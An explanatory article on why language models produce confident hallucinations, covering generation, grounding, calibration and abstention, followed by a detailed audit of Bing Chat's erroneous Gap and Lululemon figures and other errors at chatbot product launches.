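# Why language models produce confident hallucinations, and the errors in Bing Chat's financial summaries

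## What a confident hallucination is and how a chatbot composes an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by calculating which words are likely to follow the words already there. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Much of what they produce is correct, but some of it is false, and a false answer usually reads just like a correct one, with sound grammar, precise figures and no sign of doubt. Researchers and journalists call such an answer a hallucination. In an early and much discussed case, Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot in February 2023. During the launch demonstration, the chatbot summarised the quarterly results of the clothing retailer Gap and got many of the figures wrong.

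### One token at a time

A model works with tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or digits. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and so on until the answer is complete. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, gives the example of "The dog barks at the", where likely continuations include "cat" and "postman". A randomising step chooses between such candidates, so the same question can bring different answers on different occasions. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on:

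P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

Suppose, for example, that a model is summarising a retailer's results and has written "operating margin was" (operating margin is operating profit as a share of sales). For what comes next, it assigns a probability of 50% to the digit 7, 30% to the digit 6, and 20% to everything else. If 7 comes up, a decimal point almost certainly follows, and the model then gives the digit 2 a probability of 60%. The figure 7.2% therefore has an overall probability of about 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If 6 comes up instead, and the digit after the decimal point has a 50% probability of being 4, the figure 6.4% has an overall probability of about 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

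If the true margin is 7.2%, the model completes the sentence correctly in about three runs out of ten. In most of the others it gives a different number, and readers can't tell from the style which sentences are wrong. A good model with the company's report in its input would give the right figure a much higher probability, but the procedure would be the same. An early error can also spread. Once the model has written 6.4%, that figure is part of the input for every later token, and a comparison or explanation that fits it becomes a likely continuation.

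A model produces true sentences by the same procedure. It completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because, as Fisher notes, that pattern appears in the training text far more often than one ending in "Berlin". When thousands of documents repeat a fact, the likely answer is nearly always the true one. A retailer's margin in a particular quarter is harder to get right.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that errors arise because training fits the model to the overall distribution of language, regardless of the order in which it later produces words. They think it is a mistake to blame the word-by-word procedure, and point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

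### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge collection of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model acquires grammar, knowledge of the world and some reasoning ability in this way. The procedure rewards matching the text and does not separately reward truth. Kalai and colleagues prove that it would lead to some errors even if every training sentence were true.

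A pretrained model is good at continuing text, but it isn't necessarily helpful, and may well follow a question with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank responses and a second model learns to predict their rankings. The language model is then trained further to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Post-training affects how an assistant phrases its answers and how likely it is to say that it doesn't have one. According to Kalai and colleagues, developers also often use it to reduce hallucinations.

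### Adding documents to the input

Pretraining stops at some date, so a model on its own has no information about results that a company published last week. The usual remedy is grounding. The system turns the user's question into a search query, fetches some pages and places their text in the model's input along with the question, and the model composes its answer from both. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A user who uploads a report and asks for a summary does much the same thing by hand.

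Grounding works by changing the probabilities of tokens. When the input contains "operating margin of 7.2%", the tokens of that figure become much more likely. But the model still generates the figure token by token, and nothing compares the result with the page unless the developers have added a separate check. The search may also have fetched the wrong page. In a notice to Bing's users, quoted by the British magazine Prospect, Microsoft acknowledged that the chatbot would "sometimes misrepresent the information it finds".

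### Errors of fact and errors of faithfulness

A hallucination is a plausible statement from a language model that is false or that its source does not support. The definition includes plausibility because nobody would mistake gibberish for information. For example, in May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

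Those dates are factual errors: they conflict with the world, and would do so whatever the model had been given to read. A faithfulness error is a statement that conflicts with the document in the model's input, or that the document does not support. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and a summary that moves it to the region's mountain ranges. (Their own category of faithfulness is wider, and takes in ignored instructions and self-contradiction.)

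Many statements are both false and unfaithful to the source document. The two tests give different results when the document itself is wrong. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the input. Repeating 2001 would have been faithful but false. This problem seldom arises with company accounts, because a company's own report is normally the authority on the figures it contains.

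A summary can also be wrong when all its figures are correct, so checking the figures alone can miss errors. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article about an imaginary firm, TechCorp, whose quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The model's summary repeats the $2.1 billion correctly but says that TechCorp exceeded expectations. It also says that the chief executive praised a strong performance, when in the article she explained a shortfall.

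People sometimes disagree about which test applies. Liu and colleagues imagine a model whose input places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. The user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination, while one who works on general questions might not. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify what counts as true, how much of it the model could see, and which source prevails when sources conflict. An answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. Claims whose truth is unknown do not count, so this rule is narrower than definitions that include unsupported statements.

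The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" often cause confusion. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. One of their examples is a basketball report generated from a table that lists the Houston Rockets with 18 wins and 5 losses. If the report gives their record as 18–4, that is an intrinsic hallucination. If it says Houston has won six of its last seven games, that is extrinsic, because the table has no information about this and the statement might be true. Both are faithfulness errors because both are judged against the source.

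Later writers have changed the meaning of "extrinsic". Kalai and colleagues apply it to statements that contradict the training data or external reality, which brings it close to factual error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) combines the old meaning with the new one. Its example of an extrinsic hallucination is a claim about the extinction of the "Parisian Tiger", an animal that never existed, and Huang and colleagues list the same tiger under factuality. In recent papers, "intrinsic" corresponds roughly to faithfulness errors and "extrinsic" roughly to factual ones, but each paper's definitions are worth checking. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that scores on different hallucination benchmarks differ partly because the benchmarks define hallucination differently.

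### Rival names

Computer vision researchers first used the word "hallucination" favourably, for software that filled in plausible detail in blurred or damaged images. Machine translation specialists later applied it to translations unrelated to the original sentence, and it then spread to false statements in general. Ji and colleagues defend the comparison with psychology, where a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, because hallucinated text likewise seems to be based on something real.

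Critics of the term "hallucination" object that a language model perceives nothing. Some prefer "confabulation", the psychological term for filling a gap in memory with invented material without intending to deceive. That arguably better describes a model supplying a missing birthday. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted the word in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to its general framework of 2023. The profile uses the word for "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" and for output that diverges from the input. A footnote mentions commenters' concern that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines, though the same complaint could be made about "confabulation".

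The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 for the term "bullshit" instead of "hallucination". They use it in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Their main reason is that developers design language models to produce convincing text, not to represent the world, so the models are indifferent to the truth of what they produce. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they write that a chatbot is "bullshitting even when it says true things". They also object that "hallucination" suggests something unusual happens when the output is false, whereas a model produces true and false sentences by the same process.

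Fisher agrees only in part, because indifference may be a state of mind, which a machine without a mind could not have. She therefore redefines bullshitting for machines as answering a factual question without first assessing the content for truth. By that definition, models can bullshit, but developers can prevent it with suitable guardrails. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it gave a detailed story that included photographers. When she repeated the prompt in November, it said there was no record of such an incident. Fisher took this as a sign that ChatGPT had begun to check its output, although one pair of answers from a system with a random component is weak evidence. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words, arguing that none of them helps people understand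 the errors. "Hallucination" remains the common term, and it is best to treat it as a label that does not explain what causes the errors.

### Confidence, calibration and abstention

"Confident" is equally ambiguous, because it can refer to a calculation inside the model, a claim in the answer, or a manner of writing.

Model probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words or the answer it produces, such as the 0.3 for 7.2% in the example above. Users rarely see it. It also takes care to measure, because the probability of one answer can be split across several wordings ("7.2%", "7.2 per cent"). One alternative is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and distinguishes the resulting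 score from a confidence figure that the model writes out.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in words, such as "I am 90% sure" or, less exactly, "probably". The model generates these words in the same way as any others, and they may not match the model probability. Terven and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which stated confidence was often too high.

Most answers contain no such statement, only an assured tone. In the example, "Operating margin was 6.4%" had a model probability of 0.15, yet the sentence sounds certain. Precision adds to the effect, since "September 30" sounds better informed than "sometime in autumn". Without an explicit hedge, readers have to judge an answer by how sure it sounds, and NIST names the confident nature of responses as a common reason people believe false ones.

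A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and ten with 60%. If nine of the first ten and six of the other ten are correct, the model is perfectly calibrated on this set, but five of its answers are false. If all twenty appear with no indication of confidence, the reader has no way to tell which five to doubt. A model that gave every answer with 90% confidence and got the same fifteen right would be overconfident. Researchers can test model probability and stated confidence separately in this way, and a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

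Good calibration is also not enough to make confidence informative. A model that attached 75% to each of the twenty answers would be calibrated too, since fifteen of the twenty are right, but its figures would not help find the errors. The Brier score, which Terven and colleagues use, accounts for this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model that separates its answers into 90% and 60% groups scores 0.165, compared with 0.1875 for the model that gives every answer 75%.

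A model whose confidence separates good answers from bad ones can abstain selectively, declining to answer when its confidence is low. If the model with the two groups answered only when its confidence exceeded 80%, it would give ten answers, one of them false. The share of questions answered (coverage) would fall from 100% to 50%, and the share of wrong answers among those given (selective risk) from 25% to 10%. Always abstaining would prevent errors but make the model useless. A model can also abstain on one item in a longer answer. For example, a chatbot summarising a company's results could give the revenue and add that the report does not contain an operating margin.

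## What Bing Chat said about Gap and Lululemon, checked against the company reports

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 before nearly 100 journalists and analysts at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington (Oreskovic, 2023, *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft's OpenAI-powered search*). The company had joined its search engine to a language model from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and added a chat panel, the Sidebar, to its Edge browser. In the launch announcement, Microsoft invited people to ask the Sidebar for the key takeaways of a long financial report and then for a table comparing the results with a competitor's.

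Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president who gave the demonstration, asked Bing Chat for "key takeaways" from Gap's results for the third quarter of its 2022 financial year. It replied with a list of bullet points, according to Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*. The chatbot then produced a table that put Gap's figures beside those of Lululemon, which sells yoga and running clothes.

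Accounts differ on whether the demonstration was live. Mehdi spoke live, but the searches on the screen were a recording. Kniskern reported in *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report* that Mehdi told the audience the searches were real and that Microsoft had recorded them the day before so that "you don't have to watch me type every query". Microsoft therefore had about a day to compare the answers with Gap's release. No published account reveals whether anyone did, or whether the team recorded several attempts and picked one.

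### Six days without a correction

Microsoft did not stream the event but posted the video the same day, according to OnMSFT's *The webcast for today's "new Bing" announcement is up, watch it now* (2023). Gap's and Lululemon's results were already public, so anyone could check the figures from that evening. The early reaction was about the product. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models, recalled the demonstration as "really compelling". A single mistake by Google's rival chatbot, Bard, got most of the attention that week.

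Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher on search engines and AI, published the first widely read correction on Monday 13 February, a date inferred from Popular Science's *Microsoft's take on AI-powered search struggles with accuracy*. The AI Incident Database's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023) reproduces his post in full. Other people had also found some of the errors, as Kniskern added in an update, although Brereton wrote that no one had noticed them. One of these people accused Brereton of plagiarism. He denied it and said that several people had probably had the same idea.

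Brereton reviewed the whole demonstration. He raised no objection to the first three answers, on Mexican painters, Super Bowl parties and whether a particular sofa would fit in a Honda. He objected to a list of pros and cons for pet vacuum cleaners and to some descriptions of bars in Mexico City. Bing's answer listed one bar as having "no ratings or reviews yet", though it had 500 reviews on Google. He thought the Gap summary was by far the worst mistake and the most surprising, because he had assumed that summarising a document was an easy task for AI by then.

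### How the new Bing produced an answer

About two weeks after the launch, Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, published a description of the system, which Microsoft called Prometheus. When a user asked something, a component called the Bing Orchestrator generated internal search queries, in several rounds if necessary. Bing's ordinary search index returned results, which were included in the OpenAI model's input when it generated an answer. Ribas wrote that this grounding gave the model recent information and reduced inaccuracies. The system then attached related items, such as weather or share prices, and added citations within the sentences so that users could check them.

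Ribas mentioned no step that compared the figures in a finished answer with the source pages. Users had to make that comparison themselves by clicking on the citations.

The Sidebar could also use the page open in the browser. Microsoft wrote that Edge could "understand the web page you're on", but did not say how much of a long page reached the model. For the Gap summary, the relevant document was on the screen, but for the comparison the system presumably had to search for Lululemon's results. Errors could arise if the search returned the wrong quarter, if the system passed on only part of the right document, or if the model misreported text that it had in full.

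### Margins, earnings per share and adjusted figures

Gross margin is the share of sales left after subtracting the cost of the goods. For the quarter that Bing compared with Gap's, lululemon (2022) reported sales of $1,856.9 million and a cost of goods of $818.0 million, which left $1,038.9 million, or 55.9% of sales.

Operating margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the goods sold and the costs of running the business, such as staff and head office. Lululemon's operating income was $352.4 million, which gives an operating margin of 19.0%.

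Diluted earnings per share is net profit divided by the number of shares, including those that would be created if holders of share options and similar rights used them. Lululemon had a net profit of $255.5 million and 127.8 million shares on this count, so its diluted earnings were $2.00 a share.

Companies often publish two versions of these numbers. Reported figures follow standard accounting rules. Adjusted figures leave out certain items that management regards as one-offs. For the quarter that ended on 29 October 2022, Gap Inc. (2022) reported operating income of $186 million on sales of $4.04 billion, a margin of 4.6%. That income included an $83 million gain from the sale of a distribution centre in Britain. It was also after a $53 million impairment charge, which is a write-down of assets that have lost value, in this case assets of the Yeezy Gap clothing line. Without the gain and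 the charge, operating income was

186 − 83 + 53 = $156 million,

and the adjusted operating margin was 3.9%.

Adjustment moved Gap's gross margin in the opposite direction, raising it from 37.4% to 38.7%. The sale of a building does not affect gross margin, so the only relevant adjustment was excluding the impairment charge. A summary that mislabels one of these numbers therefore misstates the result, even though the number is in the document.

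### Every claim against the releases

The table below lists the claims in Bing's summary and comparison, as worded in the answers Brereton copied and in Bing's on-screen table. The true figures come from the two companies' releases. "Wrong figure" means the release gives a different number for the same item, and "Unsupported" means the release contains no such number.

| Item | Bing's answer | Company's release | Result |
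|---|---|---|---|
| **Gap: summary** | | | |
| Net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | $4.04 billion, up 2% | Correct |
| Comparable sales | Up 1% | Up 1% | Correct |
| Adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% is the reported figure) | Wrong label |
| Fall in merchandise margin | 370 basis points | 370 adjusted, 480 reported | Correct as an adjusted figure |
| Reasons for that fall | Discounting and commodity prices | The same, partly offset by lower air freight costs | Correct |
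| Adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% reported) | Wrong figure |
| Adjusted diluted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 reported) | Wrong figure |
| Items left out of adjusted operating margin | Impairment and restructuring costs | Impairment and the gain on a sale | Partly wrong |
| Full-year sales outlook | Growth in the low double digits | No full-year figure; fourth quarter could be down mid-single digits | Unsupported, and very unlikely given the release |
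| Full-year operating margin outlook | About 7% | None | Unsupported |
| Full-year earnings outlook | $1.60 to $1.75 a share | None | Unsupported |
| **Comparison table** | | | |
| Gap, cash | $1.4 billion | $679 million | Wrong figure |
| Gap, inventory | $1.9 billion | $3.04 billion | Wrong figure |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% | Wrong figure |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19.0% | Wrong figure |
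| Lululemon, diluted earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 | Wrong figure |
| Lululemon, cash | Matches the release | $352.6 million | Correct |
| Lululemon, inventory | Matches the release | $1.7 billion | Correct |

Six of the 18 items are right and seven have the wrong figure. Three are forecasts that the release does not contain, and the other two have a faulty label or description. These counts depend on how one divides the sentences into items, but most of the answer was wrong however they are divided.

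All the errors about Gap are faithfulness errors, because Mehdi had asked about a particular document and the answer departed from it. Those where the release gives a different figure are also factual errors. The Lululemon errors are factual. They are also faithfulness errors if they depart from the text that the search put in the model's input, but Microsoft has not published that text.

Bing gave Gap's gross margin as 37.4%, "adjusted for impairment charges related to Yeezy Gap", but 37.4% is the reported figure, without that adjustment. The same sentence gave a 370-basis-point fall in merchandise margin, which is an adjusted figure. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and merchandise margin leaves out costs such as shop rent.) Both numbers appear in the release, so the mistake is easy to miss.

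Bing described the earnings figure of $0.42 a share as adjusted for impairment charges, restructuring costs and "tax impacts". Gap's earnings that quarter did include an unusual tax benefit, worth about $0.31 a share in the reported figure and about $0.33 in the adjusted one. Removing it leaves $0.46 or $0.38, respectively, so the tax benefit doesn't explain Bing's figure. Gap's list of adjustments for the quarter also contains no restructuring costs.

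Bing Chat said that Gap had "reaffirmed" its full-year guidance. Gap gave no full-year forecast for sales, operating margin or earnings per share in that release, though it did repeat its forecast of about $650 million in capital spending. Sales growth above 10% for the year would also be very hard to reconcile with third-quarter growth of 2% and the company's view that fourth-quarter sales could fall.

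Despite its errors, the comparison table correctly showed which company had the higher profit margins, but it was misleading about inventory. Bing's figure for Gap's inventory was more than $1.1 billion too low, which made it look only about 9% larger than Lululemon's when it was about 75% larger. Inventory was one of the more important numbers in Gap's release, because the company's chief financial officer had named reducing it first among the near-term priorities.

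Bing gave no sign of these errors. It stated its forecasts and margins in the same flat style as the sales figures it had copied correctly, with no "approximately" or "I could not find".

### Mistakes in the corrections

The company releases support Brereton's main findings, but some of his details are wrong. He wrote that merchandise margin had fallen by 480 basis points after adjustment for the impairment charge, but that was the reported fall, before the adjustment. Bing's answer correctly gave the adjusted fall as 370 basis points.

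He also corrected Bing's full-year sales forecast by saying that Gap expected sales to be "down mid-single digits". Gap had said that only about the fourth quarter, so he was comparing a full year with a quarter, although Bing's forecast was still unsupported.

Bing listed a short 16-foot cord among the drawbacks of a Bissell handheld vacuum, but Brereton pointed out that the product in the cited article has no cord. He later added that a corded version with the same name exists and may well be noisy, as Bing had also claimed. So Bing may not have invented these details. It apparently described one product and cited an article about another, which would still be a faithfulness error.

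Brereton's broader judgements go beyond his evidence. He wrote that Bing got "all the numbers wrong" in the Gap document and was incapable of extracting accurate numbers from a document. But Bing did extract the sales figures, the 37.4% and the 370 basis points from Gap's release, and the cash and inventory figures from Lululemon's.

Journalists who repeated the story also made mistakes. Gordon gave Lululemon's true operating margin as an adjusted 19.4%, but that figure is for the third quarter of 2021, which Lululemon's release includes for comparison. The margin for the 2022 quarter was 19.0%. Gordon also described Bing's sales forecast as one for the coming quarter, when Bing had given it for the full year. Bing made the same kinds of mistake, attaching the wrong period or label to a true number. These mistakes are easy to make because financial releases print several versions of each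 figure close together.

### Where the wrong figures may have come from

Brereton described the 5.9% and the $0.42 as completely made up, since neither appears in Gap's release. But some of Bing's wrong figures appear in older releases from the two companies.

Bing's earnings forecast of $1.60 to $1.75 a share matches the adjusted forecast for the 2021 financial year that Gap Inc. (2021) published on 27 May 2021. But the operating margin forecast in that release was about 6%, not 7%. The next quarterly release, which Gap Inc. (2021) published on 26 August, did forecast a reported margin of about 7.0%, but by then the earnings forecast had risen to at least $1.90. Neither release forecasts sales growth in the low double digits. If Bing's outlook sentence came from Gap's 2021 guidance, it combined parts of the two releases and took the sales growth from somewhere else.

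Bing's $1.65 for Lululemon also matches a real figure, the adjusted earnings per share in the company's release for the second quarter of 2021. The same release lists a gross margin of 58.1% and an adjusted operating margin of 20.6%, where Bing had 58.7% and 20.7%. Those are close, but a system that had copied the wrong release would have got them exactly right. Similarly, Gap's May 2021 release reported earnings of $0.43 a share and an operating margin of 6.0%, where Bing had $0.42 and 5.9%.

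These matches suggest that Bing took some numbers from the wrong period. The search may have returned releases from 2021 along with the new ones, which would have put the old figures in the model's input. Or the model may have learned the figures in pretraining, since the 2021 releases are old enough to have been in the training data. The near misses fit the second explanation slightly better, because a model that has only partly learned a figure can easily produce a number close to it, while a copied figure is normally exact.

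The correct figures almost certainly came from grounding, which means that at least some text from the right releases reached the model. Ribas wrote that OpenAI had shared its new model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and Gap and Lululemon published their third-quarter results that November and December. The model could not have learned those results in training unless OpenAI later trained it on newer text.

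The position of the correct figures may indicate how much text the model was given. Bing got Gap's sales, gross margin and merchandise margin right, and these appear in the first few lines of the results. Operating margin, earnings, cash, inventory and the outlook all come later, and Bing got every one of them wrong. In Lululemon's release, the two figures that Bing got right are in consecutive paragraphs under the balance sheet heading. Bing missed the earnings of $2.00 a share, which are at the very top. This pattern would fit a system that passed the model only a short excerpt from each release, the opening of Gap's and the balance sheet section of Lululemon's, and left the model to fill in the rest.

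But the 5.9% can also be explained in a way that needs more of the document. Adding back Gap's $53 million impairment charge while leaving in the $83 million gain on the sale gives

(186 + 53) ÷ 4,040 = 5.9%.

The 5.9% figure is Gap's operating margin adjusted for impairment alone, which is close to how Bing described it. If the model calculated the figure this way, it made only half of the adjustment. It would have needed the operating income line to do so, but under the excerpt explanation, this line was missing. The figure is also close to the 6.0% of May 2021. The error therefore has three possible explanations, and at most one of them is correct.

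Chance matches are also quite likely because there are so many numbers to match. If the model had picked an operating margin at random between 3.0% and 10.4%, a plausible range for a clothing retailer, there would have been 75 possible values to one decimal place. Two years of quarterly releases contain up to 16 operating margins, reported and adjusted, so a random figure would match one of them up to 21% of the time. Counting near misses of a tenth of a point raises the chance to as much as 64%. Bing's answers contained ten wrong or unsupported figures. Even if all ten were random, someone who looked up each of them in old releases should expect to find a match or two.

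Lululemon's $1.65 is better evidence than a margin would be, because amounts in dollars and cents have more possible values. The match on Gap's earnings range is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four earnings ranges in the two 2021 releases are 15 cents wide and start at a multiple of five cents. Once the lower end matches, the upper end does too. "About 7%" is also weak evidence, because a round number like that could have come from many sources.

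Microsoft could settle most of this from its system logs, which would show the Orchestrator's queries, the pages they returned and the passages that went into the model's input. If Gap's $0.71 was in the input, the model misreported a figure it had been given, which later experiments have shown models do. If it was not, the model supplied a figure of its own. If the input contained the May 2021 release instead, the search was at fault. The logs might also contain the probability the model assigned to each figure. Without it, nobody can tell whether 5.9% had a high probability or was one of several figures with low probabilities, so the demonstration shows the model's assured tone but cannot be used to judge its calibration.

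A single recording cannot show how often Bing made such errors. Bing could have answered the same question differently on another run, and Microsoft had chosen the questions. But the problem went beyond one recording. In *Microsoft's Bing AI demo called out for several errors*, Kelly described a small test in which CNN asked Bing for the fourth-quarter results of Meta, the owner of Facebook. Bing began its answer with "according to the press release" and said revenue had risen from the year before to $34.12 billion, when it had fallen to $32.17 billion. CNN's reporters were looking for errors, though, so the test was not a random sample of Bing's answers.

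The demonstration shows that a chatbot with search could get most of the figures wrong without any sign of doubt, even when its makers had chosen the question and the document was public and clearly laid out. Citations and a day's delay were not enough to keep the wrong figures out of the presentation.

### Microsoft's reply and the fourfold increase

Microsoft did not dispute or explain Brereton's findings. A spokesperson told reporters that the company had analysed the report and was "expecting that the system may make mistakes during this preview period", which was why it wanted feedback from users. According to Kelly, Mehdi had said in the week of the launch that Microsoft knew it would "make our share of mistakes" and had added a feedback button for that reason.

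Microsoft gave a more specific response in *The new Bing & Edge*, its review of the first week of public testing. It reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. That figure measures satisfaction, and users who had not opened Gap's release would have had no reason to mark down the summary. For questions with direct factual answers, "such as numbers from financial reports", Microsoft planned to send the model four times as much grounding data. It was also considering a control that would let users choose between more precise and more creative answers. Ribas repeated both plans in his description of Prometheus and said the extra data was meant to improve accuracy.

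Microsoft did not publish the starting amount, so it is unclear whether four times as much would have covered a whole earnings release. Still, the plan is the closest thing to an official diagnosis, and it fits the idea that the model received only excerpts. More text would help with an answer that was wrong because the model never received the operating margin. It would probably help less with the gross margin error, because Gap's release gives the reported 37.4% and the adjusted 38.7% in the same sentence.

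## Errors at other product launches and why people missed them

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft showed the new Bing. In a promotional video, a user asked how to explain the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old. Bard's answer credited the telescope with the "very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system", as Bove reported in *A robot's $100 billion error* (2023). But the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, 17 years before the Webb telescope launched.

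Reuters reported the mistake on Wednesday, two days after the video appeared. The science news site IFLScience reported that Chris Harrison, an astronomer at Newcastle University, had publicly asked Google, "Why didn't you fact check this example before sharing it?" A Google spokesperson told Bove that the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process" and that the company was starting a trusted tester programme that week.

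Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed 7.68% lower on the Wednesday, which took more than $100 billion off its market value, according to IOL's *Google's parent company loses more than $100 billion* (2023). Nobody can say how much of that loss the telescope error caused, although headlines blamed it for the whole amount. Google had also held an event in Paris that day to show more of Bard, and O'Brien (2023), in *The AP asked Bing about sports news on LeBron's big day*, reported that investors seemed unimpressed by both the event and the error. Microsoft's launch had also taken place only the day before.

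IFLScience suggested that Bard had muddled recent headlines about the Webb telescope's first image of such a planet. That is plausible, since "its first picture" is only a small change away from "the first picture", but only Google could confirm it. People made a similar mistake when they repeated the story. Gordon wrote that Bard had called Webb the first telescope to discover a planet outside the solar system, and that the Very Large Telescope had done so in 2004. Astronomers had been discovering such planets since the 1990s, and the Very Large Telescope took the first picture of one in 2004.

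### Real details in the wrong place

Several later launch errors, like Bard's, attach a real date, place or quantity to the wrong thing.

In November 2023 the start-up Humane released a video for its AI Pin, a small wearable device that answers spoken questions. Imran Chaudhri, a co-founder, asked when the next solar eclipse would be and where to see it. The device gave the right date, 8 April 2024, but recommended East Timor and Exmouth, Australia. That eclipse crossed Mexico and the United States, as Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, pointed out. Chaudhri also held up a handful of almonds and asked how much protein they contained. The device said 15 grams. The technology site Neowin reported that a viewer, Nate Young, had noted it would take about 60 almonds to provide that much.

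Humane explained both errors in a statement quoted in Shacknews' *Humane says two pre-recorded AI Pin demos had incorrect results*. A bug in pre-release software had brought up the viewing location for an earlier eclipse, and the protein figure was for half a cup of almonds. The company then replaced the video with a corrected version.

OpenAI made a comparable mistake in July 2024 when it announced SearchGPT, a prototype search tool. In a recorded demonstration of about 30 seconds, a user searched for music festivals in Boone, North Carolina, in August. The first result was An Appalachian Summer Festival, with the dates 29 July to 16 August. A reporter confirmed with the festival's box office that it ran from 29 June to 27 July, and published the correction the same day in The Atlantic's *OopsGPT* (2024). SearchGPT had given the dates when the box office would be closed.

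The other results seemed to be correct, except for a festival in Asheville, a two-hour drive away. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "This is an initial prototype, and we'll keep improving it." The closure dates probably came from the festival's own site. If so, this was a faithfulness error as well as a factual one, and clicking through to the source would have exposed it.

Microsoft had a smaller error on the new Bing's home page, which suggested asking the chatbot for a pop music quiz. One question in the result asked which artist had released *Future Nostalgia*, *Confessions on a Dance Floor* and *Chromatica*. The given answer was Dua Lipa, but she released only the first. The second is by Madonna and the third by Lady Gaga. A reader named Nick Jarman spotted the error, according to Pixel Envy's *Bing Also Flubs Its Demos*.

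Errors like these may be common at launches partly because they are hard to notice. A company's staff would probably notice gibberish, or a festival in the wrong decade, and record the demonstration again, but they are more likely to miss a real date with the wrong label. The Decoder, a German AI news site, similarly argued that the SearchGPT error's appearance in an official presentation shows how subtle such errors are.

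Not every missed error was subtle. At its developer conference in May 2024, Google played a video in which someone filmed a camera with a stuck film-advance lever and asked Gemini, the successor to Bard, what was wrong. One suggestion, which the video highlighted on screen, was to "open the back door and gently remove the film". Outside a darkroom, that would expose the film to light and ruin the photographs. The Verge's *Google's Gemini video search makes factual error in demo* (2024) pointed this out the same day.

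### The Gouda advertisement

On 30 January 2025, Google released an advertisement for Gemini that it planned to show during the Super Bowl. In it, the owner of the Wisconsin Cheese Mart appears to use Gemini to write a description of Gouda for his website. According to the on-screen text, Gouda accounts for "50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption".

Nate Hake, a travel blogger, called the claim about Gouda "unequivocally false" on the social network X. He must have posted this within two days, because Entrepreneur's *Google Re-Edited Its AI-Generated Super Bowl Ad* reproduces a Google executive's reply to him dated 1 February. Reliable world figures for cheese are hard to find, but no expert quoted in the coverage thought the claim could be right. Ivanova (2025) reported in *A Super Bowl ad featuring Google's Gemini AI contained a whopper* that Gouda does not make the top ten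 in the United States, where mozzarella and cheddar lead. Andrew Novakovic, an agricultural economist at Cornell University, said Gouda was "almost assuredly not the most widely consumed" cheese in the world.

The executive, Jerry Dischler, told Hake that the figure was "not a hallucination", because Gemini was grounded in the web and several sites gave the same number. A Google spokesperson later told Ivanova that Gemini "drew on a website that was wrong". By then Google had removed the number from the advertisement. The company told the BBC that the shop's owner had suggested having Gemini rewrite the description without the number.

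Dischler was using "hallucination" to mean invention. On the wider definition, which covers any plausible false statement from a model, the Gouda claim would qualify even if Gemini had copied it accurately from a web page. His distinction is still useful because the two kinds of error need different remedies. Keeping a model closer to its sources may stop it from inventing figures, but it won't help when the source is wrong. The system would then have to assess which pages are reliable, and allow for the possibility that five sites with the same unsourced number copied it from one another.

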